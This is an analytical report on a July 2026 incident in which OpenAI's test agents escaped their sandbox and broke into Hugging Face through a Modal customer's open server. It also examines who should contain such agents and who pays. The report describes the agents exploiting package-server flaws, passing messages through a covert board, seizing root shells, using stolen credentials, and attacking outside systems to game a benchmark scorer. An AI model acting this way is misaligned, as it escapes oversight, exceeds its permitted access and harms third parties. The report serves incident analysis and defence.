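# Who should contain an escaped AI agent and who should pay: labs, compute providers and their customers

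## The three parties and the duties in question

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The companies that develop these models test them in sandboxes, which are environments meant to keep whatever runs inside from reaching anything else. Sandboxes sometimes fail, and the agent can then reach the open internet and the computers of people who have never dealt with the company that built the agent.

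Suppose an agent under test finds a bug in the software around its sandbox and gets online. It comes across a small web application that runs any code a visitor sends, without requiring a password. The application's owner set it up on machines rented from a cloud company and has not looked at it since. The agent sends code that takes control of the application, then uses it to break into a fourth company, whose logs record an attack from the cloud company's addresses. Something close to this happened in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents it was testing used an open application run by a customer of Modal, which rents out computing, while breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data.

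The questions are who should have prevented the incident, who should have noticed and stopped it, who had to tell the fourth company, and who pays for the repairs. Some would put the burden on the owner of the open application, some on the cloud company, and some on the AI developer.

### What each party can see and switch off

The lab is the company that develops the model. The operator is whoever runs the agent at the time. In the scene above that is the lab, but it could be an outside evaluator or a business user. The compute provider, or provider, rents out computing on shared machines, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Modal do. A tenant is a customer of the provider who runs its own application on the platform. The target is the organisation whose systems the agent finally attacks.

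The lab is at first the party best able to see what the agent is doing, because it has the record of the agent's commands and reasoning and the alerts from its own network. It can stop the test, cut the sandbox off from the network, revoke passwords and shut the model down, all of which OpenAI eventually did in July. But the lab may not read its records in time. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Shutting down the model also doesn't delete a program that the agent has already left running on somebody else's machine.

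The tenant can see the requests that reach its application, and it can add a password, limit outgoing traffic or shut the application down. According to Modal's documentation page *Networking and security*, a tenant can also replace the rules on outgoing traffic while a program is running, provided it set up the right kind of rule when it created the sandbox. The change immediately breaks any connection that the new rules forbid. Investigating past activity is harder because Modal keeps application logs for only one day on its Starter plan and 30 days on its Team plan. A tenant on the Starter plan that hears of trouble a week later may have no logs left to examine.

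The provider knows who pays for an account and how much computing the account uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how compute providers could help regulate AI, points out that they already collect such records for billing, and that they can turn off a single workload or cut a customer off entirely. But its proposals concern customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. An agent that passes traffic through someone's small web application uses hardly any computing, so the usage records that would reveal a giant training run would show very little of the agent's activity.

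Providers also mostly lack access to the content of their customers' work. In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) promises not to access customers' content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law. The same agreement lets AWS suspend a customer immediately, upon notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to any third party. So a provider can shut down nearly any workload on its platform, often without knowing much about what the workload does.

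The target sees the break-in and can change its passwords and rebuild its machines. It may not see where the attack began, because the agent arrives through a relay, a third party's machine that passes along the agent's traffic. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that the company itself had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI did not tell the company whose agents they were until four days later.

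### How a shared compute platform works

The US standards agency NIST lists resource pooling, in which a provider serves many customers from shared machines, as an essential characteristic of cloud computing. These customers, called tenants, run programs on the same hardware while knowing nothing about each other. Isolation is the separation the provider maintains between tenants, and between tenants and its own systems.

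The usual unit is the container, which, as Modal explains, uses features of the operating system to make a program behave as though it had its own hardware and files. Ordinary containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request for files, memory or network connections. A bug in the kernel could let a program in one container reach the others. Modal therefore isolates its sandboxes more strongly, in one of two ways. Some run on gVisor, Google software that handles those requests itself instead of passing them to the host machine's kernel. Others each run in a virtual machine with its own kernel, which the processor's hardware keeps separate from the rest.

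An application meant for public use needs an endpoint, a network address where it accepts requests. Authentication checks who is sending them, using a password or a secret token. A sandbox on Modal accepts no incoming connections until the tenant opens it, and the tenant can then issue tokens that callers must present. Beam, another platform, warns its customers that the web addresses of exposed sandboxes are public and they must build authentication into the application themselves.

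Egress control limits which outside addresses a system may contact. The defaults for outbound traffic are looser than those for inbound traffic. A Modal sandbox can connect to any public address unless the tenant blocks all outgoing traffic or supplies a list of permitted addresses or domain names. E2B's *Internet access*, the documentation of a third platform, describes the same default. Access is open by default because many programs need to download software or call other services. When a tenant supplies a list of domain names, Modal checks the server name at the start of each encrypted connection and does not decrypt what follows, so it can enforce a rule about which sites a program contacts without learning what the program sends there.

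Beam also warns that limits on outgoing traffic do not authenticate incoming requests. A password keeps a stranger's code out of the application, and an egress limit stops any code that gets in anyway from reaching a target. The agent in the opening scene could reach its target only because both were missing.

Isolation is a separate matter. Modal tells customers that the damage from malicious code in a sandbox "will be limited to the Sandbox itself". That is a fair description of the effect on the customer's other resources, but it is not true of the rest of the internet if outgoing traffic is open, as it is by default. An agent can attack an outside company from inside a sandbox even when the provider's isolation works perfectly and no other customer of the provider is affected.

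### Misconfiguration and platform flaw

A misconfiguration is a setting that the tenant chose or left unchanged and that leaves a system unsafely exposed, even though the platform works as designed. A platform flaw is a defect in something the provider built or maintains. If an agent's code broke out of its container and read another tenant's files, it would be exploiting a platform flaw, and the tenants on that machine might have configured everything correctly.

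The July case was different. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* traces the trouble to a customer's application that was built to compile and run submitted code, and that anyone on the internet could reach without authentication. The agent's code stayed inside that customer's container. Modal has an obvious interest in this account, but the other companies involved accept it. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had changed its blog post to make clear that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised. OpenAI reached the same conclusion, though it relied partly on Modal's own assurance.

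The line is not always easy to draw, because a tenant's own code can contain a bug, which is neither a setting nor the provider's doing. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer spoke of a vulnerability in the customer's code, whereas Modal's note describes an application that did what its owner built it to do, for anyone who asked. Modal's published division of security tasks makes the tenant responsible for both patching a bug and putting a password on an open endpoint.

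Responsibility for software from an outside supplier is harder to assign. OpenAI's agents left the lab through a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted itself. OpenAI could not have patched a bug that nobody knew about, but it had decided to connect its sandboxes to that server, so that agents could install software, and to give many of them the same login.

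Defaults blur the line between the provider's responsibility and the tenant's, because the provider chose any setting the tenant leaves unchanged. Modal stresses that exposing a sandbox without authentication is never the default, so a tenant who does it has chosen to. Modal could not make the same argument about outgoing traffic, which its sandboxes allow by default.

### Four duties

Responsibility for an incident like this includes at least four duties: to prevent the harm, to detect and stop it while it is going on, to notify those it affects, and to pay for it afterward. People who argue over who was responsible tend to treat these as one. The first three make up a containment duty, and the fourth is liability.

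An invented example shows how these can fall to different parties. The open application belongs to a two-person firm that put up a demonstration and forgot about it. An escaped agent gets in on a Friday night and uses it to attack the target. The firm could have prevented this part of the attack with a password, and the lab could have prevented all of it with a better sandbox. At two in the morning, while both of the firm's owners are asleep, the target complains to the provider, whose engineer on duty suspends the application within minutes. On Monday the lab's staff read the agent's logs and discover that it also entered accounts at three other companies. Only the lab knows this, so only the lab can warn them. By then the target has spent $2 million on repairs, far more than the $40,000 the firm has in the bank.

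The firm could have easily prevented the break-in, which is a good reason to expect tenants to use passwords but a poor reason to make the firm responsible for containing the agent. If the firm alone had to compensate the target, the target would recover almost nothing. Similarly, the provider's ability to suspend an account within minutes does not put it at fault for what happened before anyone complained.

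Notification is the easiest duty to overlook, because the party that has the information may have no relationship with the party that needs it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, writing for companies that use AI agents, advises them to ask their cloud and sandbox suppliers whether their contracts require notice when an incident that began elsewhere on a shared platform reaches them. This advice implies that customers cannot assume they will be notified.

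### The legal terms

Negligence is harming someone else by failing to take reasonable care. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a standard jury instruction, the claimant must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. Because the negligence doesn't have to be the only substantial factor, a lab with a leaky sandbox and a tenant with an open endpoint could both meet the test for the same loss.

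Strict liability is an obligation to pay for harm even without proof of carelessness. Courts apply it to some defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The claimant still has to show that the product or activity caused the harm.

Comparative fault divides a loss according to each party's percentage of responsibility, including any share that is the victim's. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), if the claimant's own negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, the jury decides the claimant's percentage and the judge reduces the damages by that percentage.

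Joint and several liability makes each wrongdoer liable for the full amount the claimant is entitled to recover, so the claimant can collect all of it from whichever one has money. The alternative is several liability, under which each pays only its own share. Legal systems differ on which rule applies to which kind of loss.

A claim for contribution lets a wrongdoer that has paid more than its share recover the excess from the other wrongdoers. Indemnity shifts the whole loss from one party to another, most often because a contract provides for it.

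Suppose the target loses $10 million, and a court assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to the lab, 30 percent to the tenant and 10 percent to the target for its own weak security. The target can recover $9 million. Under joint and several liability, it may collect all of that from the lab, which can then seek $3 million from the tenant in contribution. If the tenant is bankrupt, the lab absorbs that $3 million. Under several liability, the lab pays only $6 million, and the target absorbs the $3 million that the bankrupt tenant can't pay.

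### Where contracts run out

Providers' contracts already allocate many of these risks, but only between the provider and its customers. The AWS agreement makes the customer responsible for configuring the services properly and for all activity under its account, including unauthorised activity by third parties, except to the extent that AWS caused the problem by breaching the agreement. The customer must also indemnify AWS against third-party claims arising from the customer's use of the services. Except for indemnity payments, neither side's total liability can exceed what the customer paid for the services concerned over the previous 12 months.

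A target that never signed this agreement is not bound by it. If the general law gives the target a claim, it can sue the provider for far more than the tenant's yearly bill. The indemnity then affects only whether the provider can recover that money from the tenant, and the right to recover it may be worth very little if the tenant is a two-person firm.

The lab is usually not a party to the agreement either. Its agent used the tenant's application without permission, and no contract sets what the lab owes the tenant for that or the provider for the trouble. A lab might happen to have a contract with one of them. It might rent machines from the same provider, for example, and OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, which it first contacted as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had touched OpenAI's data. But the parties made such contracts for other purposes, and the terms may not cover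 a break-in by one side's test agent. What the lab owes the other three depends mostly on the general law of negligence and any applicable statutes.

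## The July 2026 case: an OpenAI agent on a Modal customer's server

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see the most the models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with safeguards, and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks. The research model carried out most of the intrusion. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those looked for other ways to get a passing score.

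Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents joined the attack, although Hugging Face wrote of "the agent". The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove non-public information from what they published. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so OpenAI is the only source for many events inside the company.

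### The warnings at OpenAI

The ExploitGym sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. Agents got their software through OpenAI's Artifactory server, which fetches packages from the internet and stores them. OpenAI meant to isolate most agents from one another, but many of them could write files to this server. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server to exchange messages.

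On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to make it contact internet addresses for them. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. The route stayed open, and on 4 June agents used it to reach a public relay service.

Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload set up two small relay programs on Hugging Face's hosting service, using login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting these relays to the July intrusion. Still, its agents had passed traffic through a customer's account on another company's platform six weeks before they did so on Modal.

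The missed sighting in May also affected the model that later caused the trouble. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. By his account, on 11 June, about two weeks after the sighting, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model, evidently the one that led the July attack. The model could reach the message board during training. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing systems outside its task, and that the model did this more often as training went on.

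On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym used a different flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. On-call staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other systems, but they advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic overwhelmed the server late on 4 July. On 5 July responders concluded that agents had taken over the server, after finding an unauthorised user account and scripts that let agents run commands on it. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July OpenAI had brought up a rebuilt server, removed the login that many sandboxes shared, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

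OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response were unaware of the message board. The staff who handled the 27 June alert had identified such a board, and another team had seen one in May, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

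In OpenAI's defence, none of the alerts pointed to an attack on another company, and its staff did fix the flaw they had found. But they had just learned that agents taking this test could gain control of the machine between their sandboxes and the internet. Even without knowing what the next flaw would be, OpenAI could have recognised that it was dangerous to restart two days later with the same software in the same position.

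### The escape through Artifactory

Agents were back on the internet almost at once, reaching a public bug-tracking page at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. That afternoon they built a new message board by writing messages into the names of folders. On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine that enclosed its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through Artifactory, using a flaw OpenAI had not known about.

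OpenAI ran the boundary that failed, and JFrog wrote Artifactory, the package server software it relied on. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to the release notes for a new version of Artifactory, which credit OpenAI staff with finding eight vulnerabilities. Those defects were a cause of the escape. But JFrog could not monitor the agents on a server that OpenAI hosted, and it had not chosen to make a package server part of the boundary around agents assigned to break software. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and put two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk code.

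### Four days on Modal

On 9 July one agent, while searching for ExploitGym solutions, came across a Modal customer's web application that offered CyberGym, a related test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI, the agent took control of the application and looked for signs that an earlier agent had already solved its task. It found nothing useful but kept the application as a base.

According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents gained control in stages. At 03:32 UTC an agent posted instructions for exploiting the application on the message board. Agents first ran their own code in the application at 08:30. By 11:34 they could run commands as root (with full administrative rights), but only one at a time, and by 20:16 they had an interactive root shell. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face, working from different logs, dates the first root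 command to 04:01. Nobody has explained the gap of more than seven hours. In both versions, the agents controlled the application for about four days.

The agents used the Modal customer's application throughout the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents built and maintained shared tools for reaching the internet through it. They also used it to query outside services with stolen credentials, forward requests through temporary tunnels and publish results for other agents to collect. On 12 July an agent used it to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from Hugging Face. Late that evening agents connected the application to Hugging Face's virtual private network, which gives staff access to internal systems, and within two hours they had used that connection to copy source code.

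The boundary that failed here was the tenant's application. Modal says that the agents affected no other customer's workload.

Hugging Face's first timeline, as Willison quoted it on 28 July, placed the launchpad "on a third-party provider's infrastructure". The corrected summary, which Schneier (2026) quoted on 3 August in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, attributed the launchpad to "a user of a third-party infrastructure provider". This shifts attention from Modal to its customer. A correction on 30 July also made clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym were not involved in running OpenAI's test. Dubach reports from the same correction that an unknown third party had put up the application and labelled it CyberGym, and that it had an endpoint the original CyberGym software lacks. None of the three companies has named the customer. On this evidence, CyberGym's developers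 bear no responsibility for a stranger's altered copy.

### Whether "misconfiguration" is the right word

Modal's account depends on the customer's decision to let anyone on the internet submit code. If the customer did that on purpose, the missing password was deliberate, because a public site for testing code has to accept programs from strangers. Crosley (2026), in *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark*, argues that such a service cannot distinguish an attacker from a user because its purpose is to run untrusted code.

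But accepting a program for testing is different from giving a visitor lasting control of the machine. OpenAI writes that the endpoint required no authentication and that its model "exploited the application" to establish a root shell. Nearly twelve hours passed between the first code execution and the interactive shell, which suggests that running code did not automatically give the model that control. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, mentioned a vulnerability in the customer's code to Axios, and the delay is consistent with that. This part of the failure therefore looks more like a bug than a misconfiguration.

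The application may not have been fully open. OpenAI's chronology lists a CyberGym API key, a secret code that identifies a permitted caller, among the items that agents shared on 9 July. Willison, summarising the Black Hat talk, describes an insecure application with a weak API key. Perhaps a key protected one function while another was open to everyone. If so, the owner had meant to keep strangers out of part of the application, and "left open on purpose" would be only partly true.

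"Misconfiguration" best describes how the server handled outgoing traffic. Compiling and testing a stranger's program should not require access to paste sites or another company's private network. The agents reached both, so outgoing connections were either unrestricted or restricted far too loosely. The tenant may have kept Modal's default, which allows such connections, but nobody has published the tenant's settings. The tenant could have restricted outgoing connections and still accepted code from the public.

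If the tenant's application had been better configured, the agents might still have attacked Hugging Face from somewhere else. By the morning of 9 July, agents were also sending requests to arbitrary outside addresses through Artifactory. On 12 July, an agent downloaded a 731-megabyte file through Artifactory a few hours after another had downloaded the same file through Modal. The tenant's application did make the attack easier, and agents used it to copy Hugging Face's source code.

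### Who noticed on Modal, and the other accounts

No published account says whether Modal or its customer noticed anything between 9 and 13 July. Modal mentions the monitoring controls it provides to customers, but does not report an alert, a suspension or the date it learned of the incident. The earliest dated sign that Modal knew is Bubna's confirmation to reporters on 28 July. Hugging Face knew of the launchpad sooner, because it recovered some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Whether it alerted Modal or the customer at that point is not public.

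This gap matters for any judgement of Modal. Four days of misuse would count much more against a provider that had ignored a complaint than against one that had received no warning and saw only a customer's application running code, as it was designed to do.

Modal's customer was one of several outsiders whose accounts the agents used. In a 28 July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the Hugging Face incident involved four accounts, each on a different service. Agents used one as a relay and staging path and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. Reuters' *OpenAI rogue agent compromised customer at second tech firm* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who identified Modal as one of the four services, and the relay account is the obvious match.

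The storage account appears to be the one on a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents got into that account with a login already exposed online and kept stolen credentials and attack files there from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI found no wider damage to the service. The agents also used screenshot tools and paste sites, without breaking into any accounts. A rule covering only open applications on compute platforms would therefore have addressed just one part of the route.

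### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Modal application had no direct network path into Hugging Face's systems at first. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The credentials belonged to Hugging Face users and let anyone who held them upload data.

Hugging Face's own boundary failed at the servers that automatically process uploaded datasets. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a production server to return secret credentials. By 16:07 UTC agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single worker, a program that processes datasets, to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. OpenAI eventually found that its agents had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

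Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including the agents' work on the Modal application. Of these, 7,677 took place on Saturday 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face told Fortune that most of the actions failed. One of its employees added that whenever the agent sent a destructive request to the cloud systems, it asked them only to simulate the action.

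Crosley notes that Hugging Face's list of permitted network connections kept the agents out of its production database, but a fixed password let them into another database and overly broad permissions let them spread. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to concern ExploitGym or CyberGym, and Hugging Face found no altered software that had gone out to users.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents already had answers that they expected the scorer to reject as cheating. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. Under both explanations, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a score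 that OpenAI had set them to earn.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security signals, connected the signs of an intrusion. But according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the monitoring failed to alert the on-call team. Most of the damage happened over the weekend before Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. An earlier alert might have limited the damage, although the agents needed less than a day to gain most of their access.

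### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model was behind it. It had tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

OpenAI's own alarm came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's cloud identities. The agents had returned to OpenAI's research systems and were attacking them. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and broke out of a container to take control of the machine it ran on.

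The connection to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July. Responders examining the Organization 1 account found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. It reported that it had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the Organization 1 account in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

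In that announcement OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The later chronology supports a narrower claim, that the team discovered an attack on OpenAI six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems. The team needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect the two attacks. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had shut down nearly all work with the research model's family by 23 July, though it found one more version still running on 29 July.

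OpenAI now has an automated system that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate deserves some skepticism because the company is judging its own safeguard on a case it already knew about. But the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read make it plausible, since agents discussed their cheating openly and some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised.

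| Party | What it controlled | What failed | When it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as lab and operator | The test, the sandboxes, the package server and the agents' records | Agents escaped through the package server; staff let a run continue after an alert, and tests resumed after a takeover | Saw forbidden internet access in late May; found the server takeover on 5 July; linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |
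| JFrog | Artifactory's code | Previously unknown flaws gave agents a way out | Heard of one flaw on 6 July and of the one behind the July escape by 21 July |
| Modal's customer, unnamed | The application, access to it and its outgoing traffic | Agents gained a root shell and could attack others from it | No published date |
| Modal | The platform, isolation between customers and default settings | No known failure of the platform; the default allowed outgoing traffic | No published date; confirmed the episode on 28 July |
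| Owner of the Organization 1 account | The account and its login | The login was exposed online | No published date |
| Hugging Face | Its production servers, internal permissions and alerts | Dataset processing let agents in, broad permissions let them spread, and an alert did not reach on-call staff | Cut off access on 13 July; learned whose agents they were on 20 July |

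## The view that the tenant answers for what it configures

Two applications on the same compute platform might both run any code a visitor submits, without requiring a password. One belongs to a university, which uses it to let the public try programming exercises. The other is a company's internal tool, which an employee opened to the internet for a demonstration and then forgot about. They look alike to the provider, because only the owners know which one should be open.

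This difference in knowledge is the main reason for holding tenants responsible for their own settings. Only the tenant knows what its application is for, who ought to use it and which outside services it needs to contact, and setting passwords and network rules requires that knowledge.

The tenant also chose to expose the application and gets any benefit from doing so. Modal's defence after the July incident relied on this choice, since a customer has to deliberately open a sandbox to unauthenticated visitors. It is fair to expect a tenant that does this to consider what a stranger could do with the sandbox.

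To make these judgements itself, a provider would have to read its customers' code, using staff or software, and find out what the two applications are for. It might also need to read the data passing through them to catch an attack in progress. Hospitals and law firms rent computing on the understanding that the provider will not do this routinely. However, a provider can find an open endpoint from the outside without reading any code, as the agent did, though it would still not know whether the owner meant the endpoint to be open.

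This view doesn't excuse the lab. Someone can believe both that the tenant should have secured its server and that OpenAI owes Hugging Face for the damage. The view mainly concerns how to divide the duty to prevent harm between tenant and provider. It gives much less guidance on who should stop an attack in progress or warn the target.

### How providers divide the work

Cloud companies publish their own version of this view as the shared-responsibility model, which divides security tasks between the provider and its customers. In AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers what the customer puts there and how it configures it.

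What a customer is responsible for depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual machine from AWS must update the machine's operating system, maintain any software it installs, and set the rules of a firewall that AWS supplies. A customer that rents only file storage has less to do, because AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, but the customer must still classify its data, choose among the encryption options, and decide who may read the files. Some tasks fall to both parties, such as fixing flaws, which AWS does in its infrastructure and customers do in their own applications.

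Microsoft presents the same idea as a scale. A company with its own data centre is responsible for everything. It hands over some tasks when it rents machines, more when it rents a managed platform, and most when it subscribes to finished software. But the customer always remains responsible for its data, its accounts and managing access, including deciding who may log in.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security standards for the industry, provides a more detailed breakdown in its Cloud Controls Matrix, which lists 207 security measures, or controls, in 17 groups. According to its *Introductory Guidance to CCM* (2026), the matrix shows whether the provider, the customer or both typically own each control, with separate answers for rented machines, managed platforms and finished software. The tasks it gives customers include finding and fixing "access misconfigurations",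 a term that describes an open endpoint fairly well.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementing the Shared Security Responsibility Model in the Cloud* (2024), a panel of the matrix's contributors described two kinds of shared ownership. Each side may do its part independently, as when both train their own staff, or one side's work may depend on the other's. For example, a tenant can limit outgoing traffic on a managed platform only if the provider has built a way to do it.

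David Skrdla, an auditor who worked on the guidance, said that nobody can identify an exact allocation of responsibility that holds for every service, because the division also depends on the control in question and on what the parties have agreed. The Alliance therefore asks each provider to publish its own division of tasks for each service.

### A public code-running endpoint, row by row

The July application ran on a serverless platform, where the provider runs the machines and their operating systems and starts the customer's code on demand. On Microsoft's scale, this is close to a managed platform. The table below applies the Alliance's typical split of responsibility for such a service, and Modal's statements about its own controls, to a public endpoint that compiles and runs strangers' code.

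| Item | Provider's part | Tenant's part | In July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Runs and guards the machines and buildings | None, beyond checking the provider's assurances | No reported failure |
| Isolation | Separates tenants from one another and from the host system | Very little on a managed platform | Held, according to Modal |
| Identity | Supplies tools for checking who is calling | Decides who may call, and enforces it | The endpoint required no authentication |
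| Network exposure | Keeps sandboxes closed until the tenant opens them | Decides whether to open the application, and to which addresses | Open to the whole internet |
| Application code | Maintains the software underneath | Writes and patches the application, and treats submitted code as untrusted | Agents obtained a root shell, probably through a bug |
| Outbound traffic | Supplies limits and chooses the default | Allows only the connections the application needs | Agents reached outside systems; the settings are not public |
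| Logs | Records activity in the infrastructure and network | Records and watches activity in the application | No published account of what either party noticed |

The rows for identity, network exposure and application code support the tenant view well. Either the tenant did not use protections the provider had supplied, or the fault lay in the tenant's own program. No improvement to Modal's hardware or isolation would have changed that.

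Much of the usual advice would still not have suited this tenant if it really meant to run a public testing site. Modal recommends that customers require authentication for anything on the public internet, accept traffic only from listed addresses, restrict outgoing connections to what the application needs, and treat submitted code as untrusted. A site that takes programs from strangers cannot list their addresses in advance. It could require visitors to register, but that would keep out few attackers if anyone can sign up. Such a tenant has to rely on confining the submitted code and limiting where it can connect.

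Responsibility for outbound traffic is harder to assign than the table suggests. The tenant knew best what its application needed to contact, but Modal set the open default. If the tenant kept that default without thinking about it, it did not choose the setting in any ordinary sense. The argument that the tenant chose the setting is therefore weak here, though it works well for the open endpoint.

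Another problem is that each party holds only part of the logs. Modal's records might show that a container had connected to an unusual address, while the tenant's might show which commands caused the connection. The Alliance treats investigating a suspected incident as joint work, in which the provider shares what it knows about possible sources and the customer shares what it knows about its configuration and users, but this work can begin only after one of them notices something.

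### The versions written for AI

Several organisations have extended the cloud model to AI. In *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and managers, calls it "a highly relevant blueprint" for AI accountability. The extensions make it easier to decide who should secure the parts of an AI product built by several companies, but an agent that breaks into a server owned by someone outside that group is a different problem.

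Microsoft divides an AI product into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application people use, and how they use it. Whoever does the work in each layer is generally responsible for securing it. Microsoft explains in a related document that a customer that builds its own models on rented machines must secure the models, the data and the applications. Customers of its Copilot assistant mainly have to look after their data and how their staff use the product.

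Microsoft is mostly concerned with people attacking the AI system, or the system showing its users something harmful. Its proposed safety systems filter the model's inputs and the outputs users see, and inspect the model's exchanges with plug-ins and other connected software. Such filters might block some attacks by an agent. But in July, OpenAI had removed its filters against dangerous hacking for the test, and no filter on OpenAI's side would have alerted the tenant that an agent was coming.

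The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) identifies five roles. A model provider develops and distributes models, an orchestrated service provider runs platforms that connect and manage them, and an application provider builds products on top. The other two roles are the cloud provider and the customer that uses the AI. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a 2026 update that raised the number of controls from 243 to 247 and kept the same roles.

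In this scheme, a lab is a supplier. Its models "create the underlying AI capabilities others build upon", in the Alliance's definition. This fits OpenAI when a business buys access to one of its models, but fits badly when OpenAI tests an unreleased model that it has supplied to nobody. The matrix has a group of 13 controls for model security, and Bregkou lists threats for it that include poisoned models, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and unauthorised access. Here too, the model is what needs protecting. In its guidance on planning audits, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) likewise points labs to training data, bias, robustness and ethical compliance.

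*AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) comes closest to addressing the July problem. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published it seven weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure. The framework divides AI systems into five layers and defines eight kinds of participant. Its central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, even if others do some of the work.

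CoSAI illustrates the rule with an attacker who uses prompt injection to make a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The model's developer answers for how vulnerable the model is to prompt injection, and the platform provider for keeping the damage from spreading to other tenants. The application's developer answers for the missing safeguards around the database. The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for deciding what data it could reach and for having a plan for when something goes wrong. The companies can then ask which safeguards failed and who has to repair each one.

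The framework also covers agents, on a scale from no automation to full autonomy. As an agent acts more independently, more accountability moves from its user to the application's developer and the company supplying the agent platform. At the two highest levels, the developer and the platform company share accountability for the agent's behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that only one party should be accountable. An organisation that runs such an agent should record attempts to cross the agent's boundaries. It should also test whether it can shut the agent down, every month or after each deployment.

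An example in CoSAI's framework allows 10 seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours from its first alert to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI had developed the model, built the test environment and was running the agents, so it would have held nearly every role in the framework and the many responsibilities that came with them.

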